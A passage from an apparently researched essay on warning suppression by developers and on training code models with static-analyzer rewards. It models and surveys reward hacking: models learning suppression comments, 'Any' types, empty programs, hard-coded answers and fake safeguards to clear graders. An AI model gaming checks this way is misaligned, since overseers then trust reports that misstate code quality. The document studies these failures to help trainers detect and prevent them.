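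Adding the mistaken assumptions to the false positives raises the Java figures to 45 percent for exclusions and 38 percent for annotations, which is more than in Python. These totals are probably too high, because the mistaken assumptions include warnings where the suggested repair would have complicated the code for little benefit. Hu and colleagues would probably have counted some of those as developers' decisions. A reasonable estimate is that the analyzer was wrong, in the broad sense, in about a third of the silenced warnings, give or take ten percentage points.

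The studies would still differ even if they used the same definitions. Pylint has many style rules, which developers are likely to disagree with, while SpotBugs mainly looks for bugs. Some of the Python developers explained their own reasons, whereas the researchers inferred the Java developers' reasons from reading the code.

The broad definition is more useful for training because a model does nothing wrong when it suppresses a warning that rests on a mistaken assumption, even if a researcher wouldn't call the warning false.

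### What developers say they do

For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) sent a survey to 2,000 randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, and 375 responded. Of these, 46 percent suppressed warnings in some way. The main methods were a global configuration file, annotations in the code, comments, a separate suppression file and comparison with a baseline. Annotations were the most popular among their users, 76 percent of whom liked them, followed by configuration files (63 percent) and comments (56 percent).

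The developers' biggest complaint, ahead of unclear messages and false positives, was that analyzers come with the wrong checks turned on. This fits the large share of convention warnings among the Python suppressions. Only 47 percent of the developers would accept an analyzer if 15 percent of its warnings were false positives, and 24 percent would if 20 percent were.

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, most of whom wanted a way to set a warning aside temporarily. One was afraid to turn off a warning because he might forget to turn it back on. Suppressions in the Python projects lasted a long time, which suggests that he was right to worry. Another developer wanted to record a judgment, for instance that a warning is harmless now but could matter under certain conditions. A third said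 that suppression comments make code "smell". That dislike may keep some people from silencing warnings, but only in ways that others can see.

Nineteen of the 20 also said that the explanations in analyzer warnings are too poor for a developer to tell what is wrong and why it matters. A developer who doesn't understand a warning can't reliably tell whether it is false, so developers probably suppress some true warnings that they describe as false positives.

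The 56 developers surveyed in *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts* (Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) reported that they rarely ignored an analyzer's warnings, whether they were writing code, reviewing it or building the software. This is hard to reconcile with the steady growth of suppressions in the Python projects. The researchers recruited partly through social media and acknowledge that volunteers may care more about analyzers than the average developer does. Developers who suppress a warning after reading it may also not think of that as ignoring it. One respondent did say that the effort of a repair was a factor in handling warnings. When a deadline is close, developers may put off warnings with little short-term effect, such as those about style.

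Some developers who take over an existing system also turn off warnings for the old code so that they see only their own mistakes, according to online discussions that Vassallo and colleagues started. Some companies do the same for all their developers. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes lessons from selling the analyzer Coverity, which had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. As a rough rule, customers with fewer than 1,000 reported bugs fixed them, while those with more recorded the existing bugs as a baseline and fixed only new ones. Many companies arrived at this practice independently.

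Bessey and colleagues think that leaving baseline warnings unfixed is more rational than it seems. A system with thousands of reported bugs is usually large, and much of its code has not changed for years. Any edit to that code, even to fix a bug, might break something that works. A baseline can therefore contain many correct warnings that the team decided to live with, so a trainer should not use its entries as examples of false positives.

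### The Debian OpenSSL flaw

In 2006 a developer trying to silence a warning made the encryption keys on many Linux systems insecure. The warning came from Valgrind, which is not a static analyzer because it checks a program's memory use as it runs. But users of static analyzers face the same choice between understanding a warning and getting rid of it.

OpenSSL is a library that many programs use for encryption. To produce keys that nobody can guess, it keeps a pool of unpredictable data. One function, `RAND_add`, mixes new data into the pool, and another, `RAND_bytes`, draws random bytes from it. Both contained this line, which mixes the contents of a buffer into the pool:

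```c
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

Sometimes the buffer included uninitialized memory, which the program had never filled. OpenSSL's developers allowed this deliberately, because leftover data could do no harm and might make the pool less predictable. Valgrind correctly reported the use of this memory, so anyone debugging a program that used OpenSSL could get many warnings.

Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, reconstructs what happened next. In May 2006, the maintainer of the OpenSSL package for Debian, a version of Linux, wrote to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list. He proposed removing both lines and said he did not know what effect this would have on the random numbers. Someone with an OpenSSL address replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." The maintainer's first attempt did nothing because he had changed a copy of the file that the compiler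 did not use (Kinkhorst, 2008, *Bug#363516*). The next version made the change in the right copy.

The two lines looked the same, but losing the one in `RAND_bytes` might have made the pool only slightly less random. The line in `RAND_add` mixed new data into the pool, including data from the operating system's own random source, so without it the pool received almost nothing. OpenSSL still raised its estimate of how much randomness the pool held, so it gave no error. The only input that still varied was the process ID, a number that Linux assigns to each running program. As a result, an affected system could generate only 32,767 different SSH keys (used for logging in to other computers) of any given type and size, and an attacker could try them all.

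The flaw lasted from September 2006 until May 2008. Cox thinks people would have noticed much sooner if every system had produced the same key, but the process ID varied the keys just enough to prevent that. Each program's output also looked perfectly random on its own, and he could not think of a plausible test that would have caught the problem. Systems other than Debian were affected too, because users had copied weak keys to them. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) reports that Debian suspended key-based logins on its own machines and reset every password.

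Suppressing the warning would have been much safer and would have kept the keys strong. A reader of Edge's article pointed out that OpenSSL could have told Valgrind to treat the memory as initialized, using a call that does nothing when Valgrind isn't running. Instead, the maintainer removed the warning by deleting code whose purpose he did not understand, and the deletion looked like a repair. This is a single case, famous because it went so badly, but it is a reason to be cautious about banning suppression comments outright. A developer or model that can't add a comment may make a more dangerous edit.

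### When the number of warnings counts

Training on an analyzer reward amounts to judging a model by its warnings, and some of Coverity's customers judged people the same way. According to Bessey and colleagues, managers wanted a chart in which the number of bugs fell over time, because that earned a bonus. At one company, the analyzer had found about 2,400 errors, and the staff had fixed roughly half. After an upgrade, it found 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade had "undone" his team's work and that the old version had missed so many errors.

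Managers at other customers avoided this problem by limiting upgrades to the analyzer. Some never upgraded, which guaranteed that the chart would improve. Others refused to upgrade before a release or a meeting, or upgraded and then went back to the old version. Some upgraded only the checks whose errors they mostly fixed. None of this leaves a trace in the source code, as a suppression comment would.

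Many of the engineers who ran the nightly builds were judged only on whether every tool finished with a successful exit code. Coverity sometimes rejected code that the company's own compiler accepted, and these engineers had little interest in correcting that code. They often did not understand it, and they usually would not suffer if it failed.

Programmers also tended to label a report as a false positive when they didn't understand it. One insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one position past the end of an array, which it does not. Coverity stored these labels and applied them again whenever the same report appeared, so one mistake could hide a real bug in every later run. Once more than about 30 percent of reports were false, people began to distrust the tool, ignoring it and dismissing true reports that were hard to follow. The company responded by dropping some checks.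 For years it did not report concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, because too few users could understand the explanations.

These are a vendor's stories about its customers, and Bessey and colleagues warn against drawing general lessons from one product. They don't report how many companies behaved this way. But in all the stories, people worked to improve the number they were judged by, even when it had little to do with code quality.

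The student projects are a milder example, because the students had to justify every warning they left. They left none in 16 of the 46 projects. The other 30 had 274 warnings in total, and Hu and colleagues discarded 34 because the students had left them in by mistake. So about one justification in eight was invalid, even though the projects were graded. There was no comparison group, so we cannot tell how much the requirement helped.

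Many open-source projects also put some pressure on contributors. Vassallo and colleagues read the guidelines of 176 popular projects and found that 37 percent required contributors to use an analyzer. When the guidelines specified which warnings mattered, these were nearly always style warnings, the kind that developers in the Python projects also suppressed most.

The timing of suppressions suggests that developers respond to this kind of pressure. Hu and colleagues examined 23 commits that added suppressions, 17 of which added them along with new code. In 16 of those 17, the developer had added the suppressions in a separate step before merging the work into the project. Most likely, the developers wrote the code, ran the analyzer and then added comments to clear the remaining warnings.

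## Forecasting what a trained model will do

A model rewarded for clean reports will probably keep repairing the warnings it can already repair and learn to suppress many of the others. The balance depends mainly on how often the starting model writes real fixes that pass every check and how often it writes suppressions that pass them. A trainer can estimate both rates in advance. Human habits help explain how often the starting model writes such suppressions, but they are less useful for predicting what the trained model will do, because the reward changes the initial mix of fixes and suppressions.

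### The starting mix

Code models learn from public code, which contains suppression comments, casts and exclusions, so a model has some probability of producing each of these before reward training begins. People write suppressions in response to analyzer warnings, so a prompt that includes a warning should make suppressions much more likely than the human average of about one per thousand lines of Python.

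Human rates are no substitute for sampling the model itself, because coding agents don't reproduce human habits at the same rates as people. Lee and colleagues found that agents add `any` to TypeScript about nine times as often as people do, and that agents' pull requests contain more type assertions and non-null assertions (claims that a value is never missing). Rates also varied by product. Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

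Sampling a model can miss a rare exploit. In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at coding problems and measured how often it used other kinds of exploit. Four kinds did not appear in the first three checkpoints tested, but by the last checkpoint they appeared in 44 percent of attempts at the problems that allowed them. If 10,000 samples contain no warning suppression, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, and a training run can easily draw more than 10,000 samples.

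### What the drift penalty preserves

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting probability of an output y, π(y) its probability after training and R(y) its reward. Training with a drift penalty maximizes

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the probabilities must add up to 1. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one output to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore equal the same constant, c, for every output:

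R(y) − β ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) = c

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp( R(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes this derivation. The result is older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work on control theory in the 2000s.

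Dividing the formula for output a by the formula for output b removes Z:

π(a) / π(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

If the two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and they keep their starting ratio. Now let f be the starting probability of a real fix that passes every check, and s that of a suppression that passes. If they all earn the same reward, training multiplies f and s by the same factor, so

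suppression's share of rewarded outputs = s / (s + f)

The numbers below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the formula.

| Real fix, f | Suppression, s | Suppression's share of rewarded outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 67% |

The starting model suppresses warnings equally often in all three rows, but how often it can fix them varies. At β = 0.01, a reward of 1 multiplies an output's weight by e¹⁰⁰, so at the optimum practically every output earns the reward. In the last row, suppression would then rise from one output in 500 to two in three.

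An average over all warnings can hide this. If 90 percent of warnings resemble the first row and 10 percent resemble the last, suppression makes up about 7 percent of the rewarded outputs, and more than 90 percent of that suppression comes from the hard warnings.

The weight β doesn't appear in s / (s + f), so a stronger penalty can't make fixes more likely relative to suppressions. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this. Without a penalty, a model trained on coding tasks came to exploit its grader in 49.8 percent of cases. A heavier drift penalty reduced the exploits, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

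The formula describes the best possible policy, which a real run may never reach. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when β is small and the model can't represent that policy exactly, training tends to collapse onto a few of the rewarded outputs. The starting ratio is then only a rough guide to the final one. The formula also assumes equal rewards, and even a small difference can change the ratio greatly. At β = 0.01, earning 0.05 more reward than another output multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e⁵, or about 148.

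### How a rare suppression gets reinforced

Training can reinforce only what the model samples. If s = 0.002, the chance that a group of 16 samples contains at least one suppression is

1 − 0.998¹⁶ ≈ 0.03

About 97 in 100 groups therefore contain no suppressions. But a training step usually covers many prompts, and with 32 groups of 16 responses, the model would write about one suppression per step.

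The update is larger when the warning is hard. GRPO usually divides each sample's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the resulting push for a rewarded output in a group of eight. For a group of 16 in which a share q earns the reward, their formula becomes

push = √( 15(1 − q) / (16q) )

On an easy warning, a suppression might share its group with five real fixes and get a push of 1.25. On a hard warning, it would probably be the only rewarded sample and get a push of 3.75.

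Some training methods drop the drift penalty altogether, though *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, finds that most papers keep it. Without the penalty, equal rewards no longer preserve the starting ratio. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio of two outputs changes under an idealized policy gradient:

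rate of change of log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here p is an output's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. If two outputs have equal rewards, they have the same a, and the right-hand side becomes a(pᵢ − pⱼ). As long as their reward is above average, the more probable output increases its lead over the other, which makes the next update more unequal.

Suppose again that s = 0.002 and f = 0.001, and treat everything else the model might write as a single unrewarded output. Suppressions start out twice as common as fixes. According to the equation, they are about 17 times as common by the time half of all outputs earn the reward. On an easy warning, the same effect favors the real fix, and suppression almost disappears.

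In practice, training may favor suppression more than this calculation implies. The equation treats outputs as independent, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. The comment `# type: ignore` can clear almost any mypy error, while each repair is specific to its code, so reinforcing the comment on one task should make it more likely on others.

### How well starting rates predict hacking

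The closest test of this reasoning used language models as judges instead of an analyzer. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward and no drift penalty. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often each judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates and the number of responses per training step together, and called the result the pattern's exposure.

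The patterns were so rare in the original model (19 in 174,760 responses) that the researchers fine-tuned it to produce them. The model then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern whose frequency rose sharply was the one with the highest exposure. The acceptance rate alone predicted that pattern in six of the 12 runs, and the model's own starting rate in only two. Exploitation occurred only when the model was trained on hard problems.

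An analyzer accepts a correctly written suppression every time, so among suppressions that clear the whole report, the starting rate should largely determine which grows first. With s = 0.002 and the 256 responses per step that Lyu and colleagues used, exposure would be about 0.5. In their main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off within the 300 training steps. A short run without suppressions would therefore be weak evidence that a longer run is safe.

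The timing of reward hacking varies widely between set-ups. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers secretly rewarded a small model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16 percent of the stories at first and in 47.7 percent after 100 steps. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56 percent at first and in half by step 18. These runs used a learning rate 100 times higher than the judge experiments did, which may explain much of the difference in timing.

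*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the best evidence against relying on starting rates alone. In 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, a model that hacked more at the start could take longer to reach the point where half its outputs were hacks. Models reached that point sooner with more samples per prompt or with the easy problems first. In one environment, wrong programs that happened to pass the visible tests were fairly common at first and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually took over. One possible reason is that hard-coding works on almost any problem, just as a suppression comment works on almost any warning.

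Hacking is not inevitable either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to train Qwen 3 models on coding problems with exploitable checkers. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Some of those exploits were hard to find, though, while suppression comments are documented and common in public code, so models may find them more easily.

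Several other experiments support the link between hacking and difficulty. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents that almost never cheated on the standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions that offered the same exploits. Prime Intellect's researchers also rewarded their model for following writing rules. The hidden word appeared in half of the outputs after 38 steps when the rules were too hard to follow, and after 77 steps when the model could gradually get better at following them.

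One result in *Countdown-Code* (2026) seems to conflict with this: models cheated less on hard LeetCode problems than on an easier set. The paper's explanation is that the cheat itself was harder to carry out on the hard problems. Suppressing a warning doesn't get harder in this way, because the comment is equally short whether the repair would take one line or a redesign.

### Which warnings are most at risk

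A real fix can fail to earn the reward because the model can't write it, because it breaks a unit test, or because it depends on facts missing from the prompt, such as which exceptions a library raises. These failures lower f and leave s unchanged, because a suppression comment doesn't change how the program runs.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide without training the models. Three models received security warnings while writing code. The warnings helped most when the fix was local, such as replacing one XML parser with another. When the fix required restructuring the program, the two older models often broke it.

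The table compares a forecast for models with the kinds of warning that people suppressed in the Python projects Hu and colleagues studied. The last two columns are judgments, because nobody seems to have measured f for these kinds of warning.

| Kind of warning | Rank among people's suppressions | Obstacles to a rewarded fix | Forecast for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding conventions | 1 | Few, unless other code uses the old name | Mostly real fixes |
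| Exception type too broad | 2 | The prompt may not show which exceptions can occur | Frequent suppression |
| Unused element | 3 | Few; deletion usually works | Mostly real fixes |
| Undefined element | 5 | A missing library, or attributes created at runtime | Frequent suppression, some of it justified |
| Code complexity | 6 | Restructuring can break tests | Frequent suppression |
| Security vulnerability | 8 | Few for a local replacement, many for a redesign | Depends on the rule |

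The forecast differs most from human behavior in the first row. Developers mostly suppressed convention warnings because they preferred their own style. A model's reward doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the rule, and renaming a variable is easy. For missing docstrings, a perfunctory docstring is so easy to write that the model may never need to suppress the warning.

### How far people are a guide

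Developers' use of warning suppression may help predict what models will do, because both use the same analyzers, with the same ways to turn warnings off, and the models learned from code in which people had used them. Coverity's customers also showed that people will work to improve a warning count when someone judges them by it. But few developers are judged that way, and most of what is known about suppression comes from projects where nobody was rewarded for reducing warnings. Human rates therefore probably understate how often models will suppress warnings when they are directly rewarded for reducing them.

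People also have reasons not to suppress warnings. They may have to maintain the code later, and a colleague may ask why a suppression comment is there. During training, no reviewer reads the code unless the trainer adds one. Reviewers of finished work don't offer much protection either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests by agents and people in the same projects. Among those with recorded reviews, a human took part in 42 percent of the reviews of agents' work and 47 percent of the reviews of people's work. Humans were the only reviewers for 8 percent of the reviewed agent requests and 25 percent of the reviewed human ones. Lee and colleagues found that projects accepted 45.8 percent of agents' type-related pull requests and 25.3 percent of people's, even though the agents' requests had more type escapes. The agents may have had easier tasks.

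Many human suppressions are also justified, because the analyzer was wrong in about a third of the cases researchers examined. Untrained models, however, tend to obey warnings they should ignore. In one of the benchmarks that Lunghi and colleagues used, the task required a server to accept connections on every network address, and the analyzer flagged that setting. Despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, and the tests could then no longer reach the server.

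Training with both tests and an analyzer would discourage this obedience. Removing the setting fails the tests and keeping it triggers the warning, so only a suppression, or some other way around the analyzer, earns the full reward. In the formula, f is then close to zero and suppression's share approaches 100 percent. Suppression is the right result here because the task requires the setting.

Human practice also doesn't cover everything a model might try. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six hacks that appeared when GPT-5 had to write its own kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. In one, the program called the standard routine and then passed the finished result through a kernel that only copied it. In another, it ran a kernel and ignored the output. A programmer would have little reason to write either, so a search based on human habits would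 miss them.

Human evidence is therefore most useful for listing the likely routes and least useful for predicting how often a trained model will take them.

### Predictions that an experiment could refute

These predictions apply to true warnings and to a reward that pays equally for a real fix and a suppression.

1. Suppression will appear first on the warnings that the starting model rarely fixes. A trainer can test this by measuring s / (s + f) for each kind of warning before training and comparing the ranking with the final suppression rates. If the two are unrelated, or suppression starts on the easy warnings, the central argument of this section is wrong.

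2. Supplying missing information will reduce suppression. If the prompt includes the source code of the library behind a warning, for example, f should rise. The prediction fails if suppression is just as common with the extra code as without it.

3. More unit tests will increase suppression's share if they don't exercise the fault behind the warning. Such tests catch clumsy repairs but never a comment. Tests that do exercise the fault should have the opposite effect. If both kinds of test change the share in the same direction, the explanation based on risky fixes is wrong.

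4. With a drift penalty, the ratio of suppressions to fixes on a given warning will stay fairly close to its starting value, while without one the more frequent of the two will pull ahead. It would count against this if the less frequent one regularly caught up. This is the least certain of the predictions, because both formulas ignore the way habits spread between prompts.

5. Comments that cover a single line will grow first, and comments that cover a whole file will later overtake them. People write line comments far more often, so a model probably starts with more of them. But a line comment has to match the right warning, and under an all-or-nothing reward it earns nothing if another warning remains. A whole-file comment works even if the model never sees the report. In several of the judge experiments, a pattern that the judge accepted more often likewise displaced the first winner.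 If line comments still dominate after long training on files with several warnings, this prediction is wrong.

6. Blocking suppression comments alone will shift the model to another route, such as a type escape. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two of their runs, a different one took off only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. The prediction fails if blocking the comments leaves every other route at its starting rate while many hard warnings remain unfixed.

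## What happened when models were trained on analyzer rewards

Models trained on an analyzer reward learn to write code with fewer warnings. If the reward also includes unit tests, a larger share of their programs usually works too. Without tests, small models tend to start writing programs that get few warnings because they do almost nothing. Nobody knows how many of the clean reports come from suppressed warnings, because none of the experiments with analyzers, linters or compilers counted suppressions.

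The most detailed evidence comes from REAL, the training method that Yao and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

### REAL's analyzers, data and results

The security analyzer that Yao and colleagues wrote for REAL covers 18 kinds of weakness, including SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. The analyzer traces how data moves through a program, treating user input as a source and a call that runs a database query as a sink. It issues a warning if data can get from source to sink without passing through a safeguard. It identifies safeguards by rules of thumb.

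REAL uses mypy to check maintainability. In the paper's example, mypy reports that a temperature conversion function is missing a return type and does arithmetic on a string.

The reward is the weighted sum of quality and test scores given earlier, with −1 for code that doesn't run. Yao and colleagues describe averaging the two scores, which corresponds to α = 0.5. With that weighting, a program that runs without warnings but fails every test gets the same reward as one that passes every test but triggers a warning.

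They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, an open code model, in sizes of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The weight on the drift penalty was 0.001, a tenth of what Ouyang and colleagues used. Training and testing used separate tasks from three collections:

- SecCodePLT+, with 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks on many kinds of security weakness;
- SafeSQL, with 339 and 85 tasks on database queries;
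- APPS+, with 2,038 and 519 programming problems, which mypy checks.

On APPS+, the share of the 7B model's programs that were both clean and correct rose from 10.8 to 62.0 percent. Correctness alone rose from 59.0 to 66.7 percent. Asking the untrained model for maintainable code had much less effect, raising the share of clean programs from 15.8 to 23.1 percent. Fine-tuning on clean example solutions raised that share to 86.9 percent, but correctness fell to 52.6 percent.

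The analyzer also detected security flaws that the tests missed. When the 7B model trained on SafeSQL with tests as its only reward, correctness rose from 64.7 to 87.1 percent, but the share of programs without a security warning fell from 88.2 to 5.9 percent. A query built by pasting user input into its text passes ordinary tests, so the test reward did not discourage it.

### Rewarding clean code alone

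REAL's first runs produced the empty programs and bare comments mentioned earlier. These runs used security tasks from the Purple Llama project, and quality was the only reward. Yao and colleagues added unit tests because of this failure. Under the combined reward, an empty program fails the tests, and if a test calls a missing function, the crash should lower the reward to −1.

They later repeated the quality-only training as an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to find out what it contributes. These are the results on APPS+:

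| Model size | Clean before | Clean after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.8% | 99.8% | 19.7% | 4.4% |
| 3B | 14.1% | 93.8% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| 7B | 15.8% | 94.4% | 59.0% | 56.5% |

The smallest model wrote 518 clean programs for the 519 test problems, and 23 of them worked. The 7B model's count of correct programs fell only slightly, from 306 to 293.

Part of the difference may come from what each model wrote before training. A quality-only reward gives every clean program the same score, whether or not it is correct. According to the formula in the previous section, programs with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, so the share of clean programs that are correct should stay about the same. The ablation results can be used to check this.

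| Model size | Correct share of clean programs before training | After quality-only training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23% | 4% |
| 3B | 70% | 47% |
| 7B | 68% | 57% |

The starting ratios correctly identify the 0.5B model as the problem case. But at every model size, training favored clean but broken programs more than the formula implies. The starting ratios are probably too optimistic, because a model's first clean programs are likely to be answers to easy problems. Also, a habit such as writing almost nothing avoids warnings on any problem, so it can spread between tasks, unlike a correct solution.

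The larger models may also have had an easier repair available. Solutions to programming puzzles often lack type annotations, and a model that can already solve the puzzle only has to add them. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't break the warnings down by kind, but the results on the security tasks are consistent with it. On SafeSQL, the usual repair is a local change that passes the user's input to the database separately from the query. Quality-only training on those tasks made every program clean at all three sizes, and even the 0.5B model's correctness fell only from 41.2 to 35.3 percent. On SecCodePLT+, where the weaknesses are more varied, the two smaller models each lost more than two-fifths of their correct programs, while the 7B model improved slightly, from 29.9 to 34.2 percent.

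The 7B model's steady correctness doesn't show that it repaired its code honestly. A suppression comment doesn't change how a program runs, so if the model had learned to add one to every flagged line, its warnings would also disappear and its test results would barely change. The ablation works well for detecting empty programs, but it can't detect suppression.

### What REAL's clean reports leave open

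The paper and its appendix don't say whether a program could earn the quality reward by using `# type: ignore`. They list no mypy options and never mention the comment or `Any`. Mypy ignores errors on lines with this comment by default, so a program that uses it to hide its type errors would pass unless the reward script removes comments first.

One warning in the temperature example has the label `no-untyped-def`, which mypy uses only when someone has turned on a check for missing annotations. REAL's check was therefore stricter than mypy's default and reported functions that the default would have skipped. But a model could still satisfy this check by annotating everything as `Any`, unless another option prohibited it.

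The 7B model probably got most of its clean reports by typing its code correctly, because a model that can solve a programming puzzle can usually work out the types in its own solution. The reasoning in the previous section suggests that any suppressions would be mostly in programs whose types are hard to express. A trainer with access to the outputs could check this in an afternoon by searching them for both strings.

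By contrast, Yao and colleagues don't describe any comment that turns off the security analyzer, so a model is more likely to evade it with code that only looks like a safeguard. In their own, more encouraging example, a 0.5B model in training first stopped pasting input into its query, then corrected the query's logic, and finally converted a price limit to a number before using it. The quality reward leveled off before the test reward did, so for part of the run the model was writing safe queries that returned the wrong rows.

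A more general problem is that REAL uses the same analyzers to train the model and to evaluate it. Testing on separate tasks shows that the model hasn't just memorized its training problems, but it doesn't reveal whether the model is exploiting a blind spot in the analyzers, because a trick that worked in training will also work in the evaluation.

Yao and colleagues trained some models on security tests, which run the program, instead of on analyzer feedback. On SecCodePLT+, the analyzer-trained 7B model scored 82.9 percent for quality, against 47.0 percent for the test-trained one. The same analyzer computed those scores, so the comparison favors the model that trained on it. Unit tests for functionality give a fairer comparison, and on those the analyzer-trained model led by less, 75.6 to 63.4 percent.

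### An independent grader

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) evaluated REAL's analyzer reward with tests not used in training. They trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO and compared several security rewards, including REAL's analyzer, a model trained to score the security of code, and their own system, FALCON.

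FALCON attacks the program instead of reading it:

1. A language model writes short scripts that call the new code with hostile input.
2. FALCON discards any script that replaces the code it should attack, or that performs the dangerous operation itself.
3. The remaining scripts run in a sandbox, which records what the program did.
4. Fixed rules look for evidence of harm in the record, such as a memory crash or an injected command.

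During training, a program loses the security reward only if step 4 finds a violation. Le and colleagues chose this lenient rule because they thought false alarms would repeatedly penalize correct code and push the model toward defensive programs that do less.

Every model raised the reward it was trained on. On the independent tests, however, the models trained with REAL's analyzer still wrote fewer programs that were both functional and secure than those trained with FALCON, at both model sizes. REAL's own evaluation could not have shown this shortfall, because it used the same analyzer to judge security.

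The models trained with REAL's analyzer were not necessarily suppressing warnings. They might have written code that the analyzer wrongly considers safe, or safe code that didn't do what the task required. The analyzer's reports were also useful, since a reward that combined FALCON with REAL's analyzer did better than either alone.

### Pylint and Bandit as rewards

A model rewarded only by an analyzer does not always learn to write empty programs. Ouyang and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard programming problems, with Pylint's score as the only reward, and tested them on five benchmarks. One model, Dream-Coder, improved on all five. Qwen2.5-Coder had mixed results on two sets of short Python problems, falling from 88.4 to 85.4 percent on HumanEval and rising from 82.5 to 86.2 percent on MBPP.

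Several features of the set-up may have prevented a collapse. A response earned a Pylint reward only if it contained code that Python could parse, which excluded empty answers. Pylint's score is also graded, so a model can gain a little by clearing a single warning. The models were large enough to solve many of the problems already. The experiment didn't vary these features separately, so it can't show which mattered.

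The training curves are the best available evidence about suppression. For every model, the average Pylint reward stayed well below its maximum of 1. A model that had learned to suppress most of its warnings would have scored close to 1, so probably none learned to do this within the 719 training steps. The curves can't rule out that models suppressed warnings occasionally, or suppressed only a few kinds.

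Ouyang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder on easier problems. With the Pylint reward, its HumanEval score was 88.4 percent after training on easy problems (the same as before training), 87.2 percent after medium ones and 85.4 percent after hard ones. They suggest that clean-looking solutions to hard problems are more often wrong, which makes the Pylint score a worse guide to correctness. This fits the forecast that analyzer rewards are riskier on hard tasks, but the pattern doesn't hold for every model. DiffuCoder did best on HumanEval after training on the hard problems.

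In *SecureCodeRL*, Bandit supplied 40 percent of the reward, and the rest was partial credit for how far a program got: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing something, and more for passing tests. The model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the evaluation used only 20 prompts.

Bandit gave no warnings for any program in the evaluation, before or after training, but many of the programs were not valid Python. Only 45 percent were valid before reinforcement learning, and in one of the trained versions only 15 percent were. Bandit can't find a dangerous call in a program that Python can't parse, so broken programs counted as secure. Three of the four models had an average reward of 0.40, which is what the security part of the reward contributes by itself when there are no warnings.

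There were no warnings to remove, so adding `# nosec`, Bandit's suppression comment, would not have raised the model's reward. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about suppression, but it shows why a trainer should check that code parses before counting Bandit's report on it as clean.

Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes rewarding coding agents after every step, based partly on changes in the list of compiler and type-checker messages. Zhang proves that a step never receives a negative reward if it makes no component of the reward worse. But the proof concerns the messages, and a suppression comment shortens the list just as a repair does. The reward also includes a safety score for each edit, but adding a comment is among the safest edits.

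### Static checks that an empty answer can pass

The tendency toward empty answers appeared before REAL. In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's early Codex model to write C# unit tests. Their analyzer checked each test, without running it, for good signs, such as an assertion or a call to the method under test, and for bad ones, such as duplicate assertions or conditional logic. A test with broken syntax scored −1, and a valid one scored 0 or 1 for each property. A second model learned to predict these scores, and PPO used its predictions as the reward.

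When Steenhoek and colleagues trained the original model directly on analyzer rewards, training was unstable and produced repeated assertions, repeated comments or empty tests. An empty test passes some of the checks because it has no duplicate assertions or conditional logic. They dealt with the problem by first fine-tuning the model on tests that met most of the standards, and by choosing the saved version that did best on all the properties together, including those it wasn't trained on.

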